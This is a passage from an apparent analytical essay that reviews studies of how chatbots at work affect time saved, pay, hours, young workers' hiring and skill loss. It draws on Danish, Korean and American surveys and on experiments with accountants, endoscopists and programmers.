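In workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, about 8 per cent of users said that chatbots had given them new kinds of task. Where employers had taken such steps, the share was about 17 per cent. The researchers asked these users to describe the new tasks in their own words and sorted the ones that involved AI.

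| New work involving AI | Share of tasks | Example | Does it need judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing drafts, ideas or data summaries with AI | 42% | A marketer prompts a chatbot until it writes a usable product description | Sometimes, but much of it is still drafting |
| Reviewing AI output, ethics and compliance | 35% | A teacher tries to detect homework written by AI | Yes, if the reviewer can tell what is wrong and act on it |
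| Fitting AI into the work | 26% | A lawyer writes an organisation's rules for using chatbots | Often |

The published shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent. The last column is an interpretation of the task descriptions, since the survey did not ask how much judgement the tasks took. Even if every task in the bottom two rows takes a lot of judgement, those rows cover only around three-fifths of the new tasks, and at most 17 per cent of users had any new tasks. The new tasks may well matter to the people who do them, but they are far too rare to account for most of the time that chatbots saved.

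Some of the new work also falls on people who saved no time with AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported that chatbots had given them extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use. This work takes judgement, but AI hadn't removed any of their routine work.

Employers' policies seem to affect both time savings and new tasks. Users whose employers offered only training were 7.8 percentage points more likely to report new tasks than users whose employers took no initiative, but 6.5 points less likely to report saving time. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that such training aims to prevent misuse. An employee who learns to check every figure in a chatbot's draft will save less time than one who sends it on unchecked, but may be using the tool better. Where employers also encouraged chatbot use and provided a chatbot, users were about 12 points more likely to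 report saving time than those whose employers took no initiative.

### Pay and hours barely moved

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on users' pay or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. They used difference-in-differences to compare how pay had changed since November 2022 for people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement and for similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. The users earned about 9 per cent more, but the gap was about as large before ChatGPT existed.

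That limit is tight, but the time saved was only 3 per cent. The data rule out a 3 per cent rise in pay, which would have given users the full value of that time, but can't rule out a rise of 1.5 per cent, which would have given them half. The result for heavy users is harder to attribute to small time savings. People who said they saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot, over an eighth of the working day, also saw no detectable change in pay.

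Results for single occupations are less precise, but none shows a significant effect. For accountants, this is consistent with Choi and Xie's finding that heavy users of AI spent less time on data entry, because people can change tasks without being paid more or working longer. But it makes it less likely that AI use alone produces anything like the 21 per cent more billable hours in their comparison, unless accountants billed for more of the hours they already worked.

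Humlum and Vestergaard think the change did not show up in pay or hours because firms absorbed it by reorganising tasks. If that means new tasks, it can explain only part of the result, because more than four-fifths of users had none. They also consider that employees may overestimate the time they save, as software developers have, or may accept the same pay because their work has become easier or more interesting. Among users, 97.7 per cent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

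The records also do not capture two of the ways employees can use a saved hour. An employee who is paid for 37 hours and spends two of them chatting has the same recorded hours as one who spends all 37 on difficult cases. Someone who answers prompts at home in the evening without extra pay probably also has the same recorded hours.

Users did change occupation more often. By December 2024, their average hours in a newly entered occupation exceeded those of non-users by about 4 per cent of a full-time job. The link was strongest in IT support and also appeared among office clerks, where newcomers don't need a licence and can often choose their own tools. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them move into better work, but people often change occupation because the new job pays more. Comparing the switchers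 with non-users who also changed occupation would better show what chatbots contributed.

### Young workers and the firms that adopted chatbots

A study of current employees can miss assistants whom the firm never hired. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, including among software developers, lawyers and marketing staff. They could also check whether the declines happened at firms that had adopted chatbots, which researchers with only exposure scores cannot do.

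The share of young workers changed in much the same way at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at those that didn't, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even if the share had fallen by that much at all of them as a result, the overall share would have dropped by only 0.14 points. It actually fell by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8 per cent. Chatbot adoption can therefore explain less than a quarter of the decline, and it may explain none of it.

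This is the best evidence so far against the idea that chatbots had already replaced junior staff by the end of 2024. It doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because a firm might stop hiring graduates if it expects software to do their work, whether or not it has encouraged anyone to use a chatbot. The comparison group also included chatbot users, since about 41 per cent of workers had used one at work even where the employer had taken no initiative. The data also end before the wide use of coding agents and similar tools, which can complete whole tasks and so could affect junior jobs more than a tool that drafts an email.

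### Korea: more time off within the working day

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, came to a different conclusion about where the time went. The two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 workers in all kinds of occupations in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8 per cent. About half reported saving little or no time, a small group reported savings of more than 20 per cent, and some said their work now took longer.

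The average may be too high. Suh and Oh also report savings by occupation, and the largest is 2.8 per cent, among professionals. The average for all users can't be higher than the largest group average, so the occupational figures may include people who did not use AI that week.

The survey also asked workers to estimate their current volume of output on a task, taking their volume before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. People who had saved a lot of time were no more likely to have increased their output than people who had saved none.

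Suh and Oh take the near-zero correlation between time saved and extra output as a sign that workers kept the gains, but it is also compatible with higher output. Suppose a tool makes two clerks 10 per cent faster. One produces as much as before, finishes early, and reports time saved but no extra output. The other works the same hours, produces 10 per cent more, and reports extra output but no time saved. Both have gained, yet the one who saved more time produced less extra output. A population that mixes such clerks with workers who both save time and produce more could easily show no correlation.

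Output is also hard to estimate, especially for a manager or a nurse, and errors in people's estimates would make any real relationship look weaker. Over a third of users said their output had fallen. Many of them said they weren't yet used to the tools, which is plausible, but it is surprising that so many would keep using something that reduced their output.

The direct measure of leisure is more convincing. Respondents gave their total hours at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Among users, AI raised the share of time at work spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

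But half an hour is only part of the time saved. If someone is at work for 40 hours and actually works for 35 of them, a 3.8 per cent cut in working time frees 80 minutes, of which 31 become leisure on the job. The other 49 minutes may have gone to shorter days or to tasks that the survey did not capture. So leisure seems to be an important use of the saved time, but these averages don't support Suh and Oh's description of it as the main one.

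Workers valued the time they saved. On a scale from −5 to 5, workers who had saved 10 per cent of their working time rated the change in their job satisfaction about 0.4 points higher than workers who had saved none but had the same change in output. A 10 per cent increase in output was associated with a rating only 0.07 points higher.

### Fulfilling work is not always the work that remains

Suh and Oh asked respondents which of their tasks gave them "personal fulfillment or a sense of achievement". This question is closer than the Danish one to the claim that language models free people for better work. The share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

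On average, a single task accounted for about 70 per cent of the time a user saved, so the effect on a user's work depends heavily on which task that was. The biggest savings came in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8 per cent) and in developing educational materials (9.8 per cent). Many people would be sorry to lose these tasks. The few tasks that took longer mainly involved physical coordination or handling customers' complaints.

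If someone spends 20 hours a week on fulfilling tasks and 20 on dull ones, and AI saves two hours of the dull work, the fulfilling share rises from 50 to 53 per cent. If AI saves two hours of the fulfilling work instead, the share falls to 47 per cent. In both cases, the final share also depends on how the worker uses the two saved hours.

The tasks people find fulfilling are not always the ones that require judgement. A teacher may enjoy making a worksheet that a chatbot could produce equally well, while deciding whether to refund an angry customer takes judgement and may give no satisfaction. Software can therefore leave people with more decisions and a worse job, as some less skilled agents found when they sold credit cards alongside a bot.

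To explain their results, Suh and Oh use a model in which a worker completes a task with efficiency *τ*. AI raises this by a proportion *α*, but prompting, checking and coordination reduce it by *κ*. The new efficiency is (1 + *α*)*τ* − *κ*, so AI speeds up the task only if *ατ* is greater than *κ*. Suppose a clerk normally handles 10 letters an hour and AI adds 30 per cent, raising the rate to 13 before checking is counted. If checking reduces the rate by 2 letters an hour, the clerk handles 11. If it reduces the rate by 4, the clerk handles 9, fewer than without AI.

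The worker then decides whether to use any net gain for more work, which may bring higher pay, for leisure, or for a more fulfilling task. A salaried clerk who has to answer 80 letters a day gains little from answering 88, so Suh and Oh expect such workers to choose leisure. In jobs with higher rewards for output, more of the gain should go into extra work.

The model is useful for distinguishing gross from net savings, but Suh and Oh don't estimate *α* and *κ* separately. With suitable values it can fit almost any result, including longer hours and lower output. It also leaves the choice to the worker, whereas an employer who notices that everyone finishes early can remove the leisure by raising the target from 80 letters to 88.

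### How much of the difference is in the question?

The Danish and Korean researchers asked quite different questions, so their results may not be as contradictory as they look. Fewer than 10 per cent of Danish users who had saved time expected to take more breaks or leisure, while leisure rose noticeably among Korean users.

The Danish survey asked people what they would do with saved time. "Spend more time on other tasks" is the respectable answer, even in a confidential survey by the national statistics office. The Korean survey asked for hours at work, hours actually worked and changes in the time spent on tasks. Respondents could therefore report idle time as a number, which they may have found easier than saying that they had used AI to take longer breaks.

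The same person could produce both results. Someone who saves 80 minutes a week might spend 50 on other tasks and 30 on longer coffee breaks. In Denmark this person would probably tick "other tasks" and might not think to tick "breaks". In Korea the 30 minutes of breaks would count in full.

The two figures also measure different things, a share of people in Denmark and an average amount of time in Korea. If 13 per cent of users spent an extra 10 per cent of their work time on leisure and everyone else spent no extra time on it, the average would rise by 1.3 points, as in Korea, although very few people had taken more leisure. Individual increases that large are possible, because a small group had savings above 20 per cent.

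Wording could therefore explain much of the contrast, but we can't tell how much from these data. The Danish survey was done half a year earlier and covered 11 mostly office-based occupations, while the Korean one also included factory and service workers. Employers in the two countries may also react differently when staff finish early. A fair test would ask the same workers both sets of questions, ideally in random order.

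### Americans save more time, but very unequally

The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, provides the most comparable American figures. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports that 45.2 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7 per cent six months earlier. Workers used it for 6.3 per cent of all working hours and saved 2.2 per cent. On these figures, people did in an hour with AI what would otherwise have taken them about an hour and 20 minutes.

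| | Denmark | Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Late 2024 | May–June 2025 | May 2026 |
| Workers covered | 11 exposed occupations | All occupations | All occupations |
| A "user" is someone who | has ever used a chatbot at work | used AI for work in the past week | uses AI for their job |
| Time saved by users | 3% | 3.8% | about 5% |
| Time saved across all workers covered | just under 2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

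The American figure for users and the Danish figure for all workers are rough calculations from the published shares. The figures may rise over time because the tools improved, but also because the countries and definitions differ. The highest figure for users is about two hours in a 40-hour week, which is useful but not enough to turn a clerical job into an advisory one.

The time saved is also unevenly spread among workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 who were in work. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all hours saved. A real change in what these people do at work seems possible, since they have a whole working day each week to reallocate.

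The savings are probably larger in this survey than they would be in a fully representative one. Lazer and colleagues recruited people online rather than by random sampling. They weighted the answers to match the population, but people who fill in online surveys may still be keener on AI. Half of the saved hours went to 8 per cent of workers, who each saved at least eight hours a week. The average across all workers is therefore at least 1.3 hours a week, or over 3 per cent of a 40-hour week, compared with 2.2 per cent in the tracker.

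Among workers with a graduate degree, 59 per cent saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20 per cent of those whose education ended with high school. Most of this gap exists because more of the workers with graduate degrees use AI. About 74 per cent of them used it at least monthly, compared with 30 per cent of high-school graduates. Among these users, about 80 and 67 per cent respectively saved at least an hour. If high-school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees, and the same share of users saved time as now, 49 per cent of all high-school graduates would save time and the gap would shrink from 39 points to 10. However, their jobs may offer fewer uses for AI. Only 20 per cent of workers in hospitality and service saved an hour a week, compared with 74 per cent in information and technology.

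The people whose jobs contain the most repetitive text processing may therefore not be the ones who save the most time. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that AI users are more likely to have good-quality jobs already. If a survey found that AI users' work involved more judgement than other people's, it would be weak evidence that AI caused the difference, which may well have existed before AI.

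Managers may also have an unusually favourable impression of AI. Gallup found that 21 per cent of leaders called its effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13 per cent of staff who don't manage anyone. Leaders were also about twice as likely to use it frequently. A manager who spends most of the week making decisions may find that AI reduces the reading in between, and expect it to do the same for a clerk.

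Gallup's survey on changes in working time comes closest to testing the claim directly. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users said they spent less time searching for information and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. The time savings match what firms promise, but the lack of change in mental effort fits less well, because people who had moved from routine writing to difficult decisions might be expected to find their work more demanding. Perhaps they used the time for work of similar difficulty, or AI made some of the decisions easier too.

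### Are people working longer?

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, studied American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which people record what they did during a day. They found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The pattern also appeared after ChatGPT's release.

The two studies measure different things, so this result may not conflict with the Danish one. Jiang and colleagues compare occupations by their exposure to AI rather than by its use. Lawyers count as exposed, so if demand for them rose for some other reason, their longer days could look like an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation.

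Comparing users with non-users would miss the effect if chatbots led both groups to work longer by the same amount. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also measured the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours worked in Denmark. It stayed at about 20 per cent before and after ChatGPT, which makes a large common effect unlikely.

A better reason to take the diaries seriously is that they can record unpaid work, such as an evening spent finishing a report, which payroll records would usually miss. Paid hours could stay the same while people worked longer, as some employees did at the American technology company that Ranganathan and Ye studied. But in the randomised trial, office workers who used Copilot regularly worked less outside their usual hours. That trial is stronger evidence of cause than either national study. The diaries also end about a year after ChatGPT's release, and few people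 used it heavily in that first year, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI.

The Danish study is thus the better guide to how chatbots affected paid hours up to 2024, and it found almost no effect. People may still be doing more within those hours. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66 per cent of workers at places where almost everyone used AI said that their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people used it. AI need not have caused the difference, since demanding employers may be quicker to promote it. Still, the large gap suggests that the leisure Korean workers gained in 2025 may not last once employers know how much time the tools save.

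So far, most executives have seen little change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and Merola and colleagues report the executives' forecasts. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, the survey found widespread adoption but little perceived effect on employment or productivity. The Interview Guys, a careers blog, reports that 89 per cent saw no measurable effect, a figure apparently from the same survey.

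The employees who report saving time may still be right. If workers save 2 per cent of their hours and spend some of that on breaks and some on checking, the remaining gain may be too small for an executive to notice among changes in prices, orders and staff. Executives also forecast that productivity will rise by 1.4 per cent over three years, which is less than the share of working hours that Americans say AI already saves. Either executives doubt those savings, or they expect that much of the saved time won't lead to extra output.

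## Skill loss: whether people keep the judgement they are asked to use

In most jobs, chatbots have so far saved at most an hour or two a week. Which tasks people hand over may matter more than how long they took, because people gain and keep skills through practice. Those who claim that automation frees people for judgement assume that people will still have good judgement once software does the work they learned it from.

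Deskilling can mean that a job comes to need less skill or that a worker loses skill. A firm may welcome the first, since more people can do the job. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes an expert getting worse from a beginner never gaining the skill. An expert who is out of practice can often relearn, but a beginner may not know what is missing. None of this does much harm if nobody needs the skill any more, but it becomes a problem when a person still has to answer for the result.

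### What would be left of a job without its AI tasks

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how the skill content of American jobs would change if workers lost the tasks that people already bring to Claude, Anthropic's model. They matched Claude conversations to the US government's list of tasks in each occupation. The government doesn't publish the schooling each task requires, so they trained a model to predict it from the task's description.

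The average task in the economy needs 13.2 years of schooling by this measure, while the average task people bring to Claude needs 14.4. Removing those tasks would therefore make the remaining work in most jobs less skilled, the opposite of what firms promise.

Travel agents, for example, would lose planning and selling tours (13.5 years of schooling) and working out what a trip costs (13.4), but keep printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payment (11.5). If each task took a quarter of the day, the average would fall from 12.6 years to about 11.8. For property managers the average would rise, because they would lose record-keeping and rent comparisons but keep negotiations and board meetings.

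The calculation assumes that a task leaves the job as soon as it appears in Claude's data, and that nothing replaces it. But in just over half of the conversations on Claude's consumer site, people worked through the task with Claude instead of handing it over. Claude also failed at about a third of college-level tasks, by its own assessment. The calculation also uses schooling to measure skill. Appel and colleagues point out that this measure counts wiring a circuit breaker as low-skilled, although it takes expertise.

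Travel agents show how misleading the first assumption can be. Websites have sold tickets and taken payments for decades, and the agents who stayed in business moved into planning expensive trips. If AI took over the planning too, the more likely result would be fewer travel agents, since hardly anyone would pay a person just to print tickets. The estimate is more useful as evidence that people also use AI for non-routine work than as a forecast of how their jobs will change.

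### Why supervising a machine takes practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can erode a worker's skill. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that the person no longer practises. Operators become clumsier, and they find it harder to recall how the process behaves because they learned that by acting and seeing what happened.

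Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so operators need more skill than before even though they now have less. Bainbridge noted that early automated plants relied on operators who had spent years running them by hand, experience their successors would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

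Her argument applies quite directly to an accountant who used to code 1,000 transactions a month and now reviews the 100 that the software is unsure about. The accountant gets a tenth of the practice and sees few of the ordinary entries that make an odd one stand out. But those 100 are the difficult ones, and people may learn more from them than from 900 routine ones such as electricity bills. The argument also doesn't apply where the software is so reliable that nobody ever needs to take over.

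### Accountants who forgot a task

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe an accounting company in northern Europe, with nearly 1,000 employees, where staff did have to take over from software. The researchers went there in 2016 to ask about automation in general, and were surprised to hear experienced accountants say they were struggling with a task that software had done for them until recently. The researchers first published the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and kept interviewing staff until 2020.

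The task was managing fixed assets, such as vehicles and buildings, which lose value over time. Suppose a client buys a van for €40,000. The client's accounts spread the cost evenly over five years, at €8,000 a year, but tax rules let the client deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year, which is €10,000 in the first year and €7,500 in the second. The accountant has to track the gap between the van's remaining value in the accounts and its remaining value for tax, which is €2,000 after one year and €1,500 after two. A client may have hundreds of such assets, and the rules change often.

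In 2008 the firm bought a program that did all this. Accountants entered the price and the method, and the program produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The firm took precautions. The program could display explanations of its calculations, and one accountant attended outside courses and passed on what they learned.

Over seven years, the other accountants stopped following how the program reached its figures, keeping up with tax law and checking the reports before sending them. These habits had maintained their skills. One accountant copied the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office. Another said of the reports that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Because the program was nearly always right, nothing went wrong, and managers saw no reason to insist on training.

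In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that could not do the task. The accountant who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, because the accountants didn't know the old program had done this. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors.

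The accountants then relearned the task. They studied tax law and the old program's manual, worked out the program's calculations in Excel and attended courses that were now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. One described checking figures by hand as "painstaking", but said it made the whole process clearer.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Lost skill was only part of the problem, because the new system did less and the one specialist had left. The firm might have struggled even if everyone else had remembered what they once knew. Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the program arrived, and it had kept them from ever learning the harder cases.

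The firm may still have gained overall, because it saved time for seven years before it had to relearn the task. If it had kept the program, its staff's lack of knowledge might never have caused an error. But the accountants were legally responsible for reports they could not have checked, and the firm depended on its supplier more than managers realised.

The program followed fixed rules, unlike a language model. Language models make more mistakes, so an accountant who stopped checking their output would let errors through much sooner. More frequent mistakes might also keep people alert, as they seem to have done for the recruiters given a weaker algorithm in Dell'Acqua's experiment. The risk of skill loss may therefore be greatest when a tool is good enough that people stop checking its output but still makes mistakes they need to catch.

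### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The accounting case relies only on recollections, but a study of doctors provides numbers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had become used to it.

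In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the next three months, they used AI for only some patients. In the 648 examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed. Including those with AI, the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly three-quarters more than in the first, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have been healthier. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations in the second period, fewer than they had found without it in the first. AI usually raises detection in trials, so this suggests that something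 besides lost skill contributed to the fall.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Perhaps they had got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark the screen, and looked less carefully when the software was off. That would be just as bad for patients, but doctors could probably correct a habit faster than they could rebuild a skill.

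This system recognised images, so it was not a language model either. This case and the accounting one make it plausible that professionals lose skill when they hand over the task itself, but neither can show how much skill people lose by using a chatbot.

### Learning to code with an assistant

The best evidence on beginners comes from an experiment with a language model. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio with or without an AI assistant. Trio is a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, and none of the participants had used it before.

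They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other parts of the program ran, and code that retrieved records and handled any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half could also use an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write a complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz, without AI, that tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find errors in it.

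The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports a gap of 17 per cent. They were not significantly faster. The time saving may be slightly understated, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the gap.

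From screen recordings, they also sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
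| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent on the quiz, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69 per cent. People without AI scored about the same as the bottom group, so half of the users seem to have learned as much as they would have on their own. That half also took about as long as people without AI, who needed around 23 minutes. Those who let the assistant write everything saved a few minutes but learned much less.

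Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Each row also includes only two to seven people, so one or two unusual participants could change the averages a lot. The results are therefore weak evidence that firms should tell beginners to ask about concepts.

It is also doubtful that the participants were mostly beginners. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers, but the paper reports that more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They already knew how to program but were new to Trio. The results therefore show how AI affects people who are learning a new tool, and someone still learning to program might lose more or less skill.

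The participants also had little reason to learn. They received a flat fee of $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and most would probably never use Trio again. Several people in the AI group said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention. A programmer who expects to work with Trio for a year might read the assistant's code more carefully. But today's coding agents require less of the user than a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

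By contrast, the customer service agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study stayed faster when their assistant crashed after months of use. They had seen the same kinds of problem many times and could watch how each customer responded to a suggestion, while the programmers had one attempt at two tasks. The studies also measured different things. An agent may remember which reply works without knowing why, and so work faster but perhaps not score well on a quiz.

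Help from AI doesn't always leave lasting skills. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, but not after they lost access to it. The researchers compared the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while they have it on.

### Who will gain the experience

Beginners can learn at work only if somebody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), three Stanford economists tracked employment up to June 2026 using records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data throughout.

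The economists ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

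Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. The declines were largest in occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them rather than work on tasks with it. Experienced workers did better in jobs that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice, such as how to resolve a conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the textbook knowledge beginners bring and make experience more valuable.

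If so, firms would want more experienced people while training fewer of them. Suppose a profession needs 100 new senior staff a year, and half of all beginners reach that level after ten years. It has to hire 200 beginners a year. If it hires only 160, it will be 20 senior staff short each year, but the shortfall won't appear for ten years. A single firm has little reason to train more beginners, because a competitor could hire them after it had paid for their training.

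The shortage would not arise if AI also reduced the number of seniors that firms need. Beginners might also learn faster with AI, as new customer support agents did. And it is still in dispute whether AI is the reason that firms stopped hiring juniors.

The estimates depend a lot on what researchers adjust for and whose records they use. The table shows how much worse employment did for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

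| Data and adjustment | Period | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, no adjustment | November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 |
| ADP, adjusted for exposure to interest rates | Same | 18 |
| ADP, adjusted for remote work | Same | 15 |
| ADP, adjusted for share of graduates | Same | 9 |
| ADP, adjusted for all three | Same | 8 (not significant) |
| ADP, no adjustment | 2022 to 2024 | 13 |
| National survey by the US Census Bureau | 2022 to 2024 | 2 (not significant) |

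Adjusting for interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, makes no difference to the gap. The gap also remains if one leaves out the technology industry, Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026). Remote work is harder to rule out, because other researchers, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link between exposure and young people's hiring.

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Graduates whose studies the pandemic disrupted may have been less prepared for work, and they tend to enter exposed occupations. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is best at what people learn at university. These two explanations are hard to separate with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

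Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also started to fall relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. It had risen by about 13 points early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal, which was more or less complete when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A correction alone should have ended there, but relative employment fell another 17 points. The timing suggests that language models may have contributed, though other changes that affect young office workers could have continued over the same years.

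The difference between ADP and the national survey is the most serious problem. ADP's sample contains too many large firms, so it may miss young people who found work in small new ones. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects the Census Bureau's revisions to its population figures. The economists describe their results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

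SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, though the Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young Americans have probably found it harder to enter these occupations, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

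### Remedies that researchers have tested

The accounting firm restored its staff's skills by making them do the task again, but only after errors had reached clients. Preventing the loss would be better, and several experiments have tested changes to how people use AI while they work or learn.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that restricted people's use of a language model at the start of a task. In one, students had to come up with their own ideas before consulting a model. They did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI. In another, people whose use was restricted at the start remembered more of the material and thought about it more critically, provided they had enough time.

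People don't always have to work harder to learn. In a third experiment, people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort during practice than others did, but later wrote better letters on their own, even compared with people who had personal feedback from human editors. Studying a good example may teach more than struggling alone, as long as the learner then has to write something without it.

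In their own experiment, Kewenig and colleagues tested prompts that make users reflect. They asked 297 American workers to write two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work at a large company. For the first brief, about half of the participants had to state in a panel who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how deep it should go before the model would write a draft. A second panel then offered choices about the analysis, structure and points to consider. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

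The panels raised the quality of the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People who had used them also did slightly better on the second brief, by 0.07 points, and gave the model clearer instructions. They seem to have learned something about directing AI that lasted at least until the next task. The researchers graded the briefs with a language model they had calibrated against human ratings.

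These gains are small for the time they took. People with the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes. A firm whose staff wrote every document this way could lose much of the time AI saved, though the carry-over suggests occasional practice might be enough.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether people keep the skills they need to judge AI's work. Participants wrote both briefs with AI, and nobody tested whether they could write one alone or spot a false claim in a draft. There was some evidence that people who had used the panels remembered more three days later, but the question covered only the topic they had written about, and about half of the participants did not answer it.

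Workers may dislike such remedies even when they help. Those who had the panels wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, so many would probably switch the panels off if they could. Getting people to practise without AI may be just as hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers made the rule stricter for the next pilot, and about a quarter still broke it.
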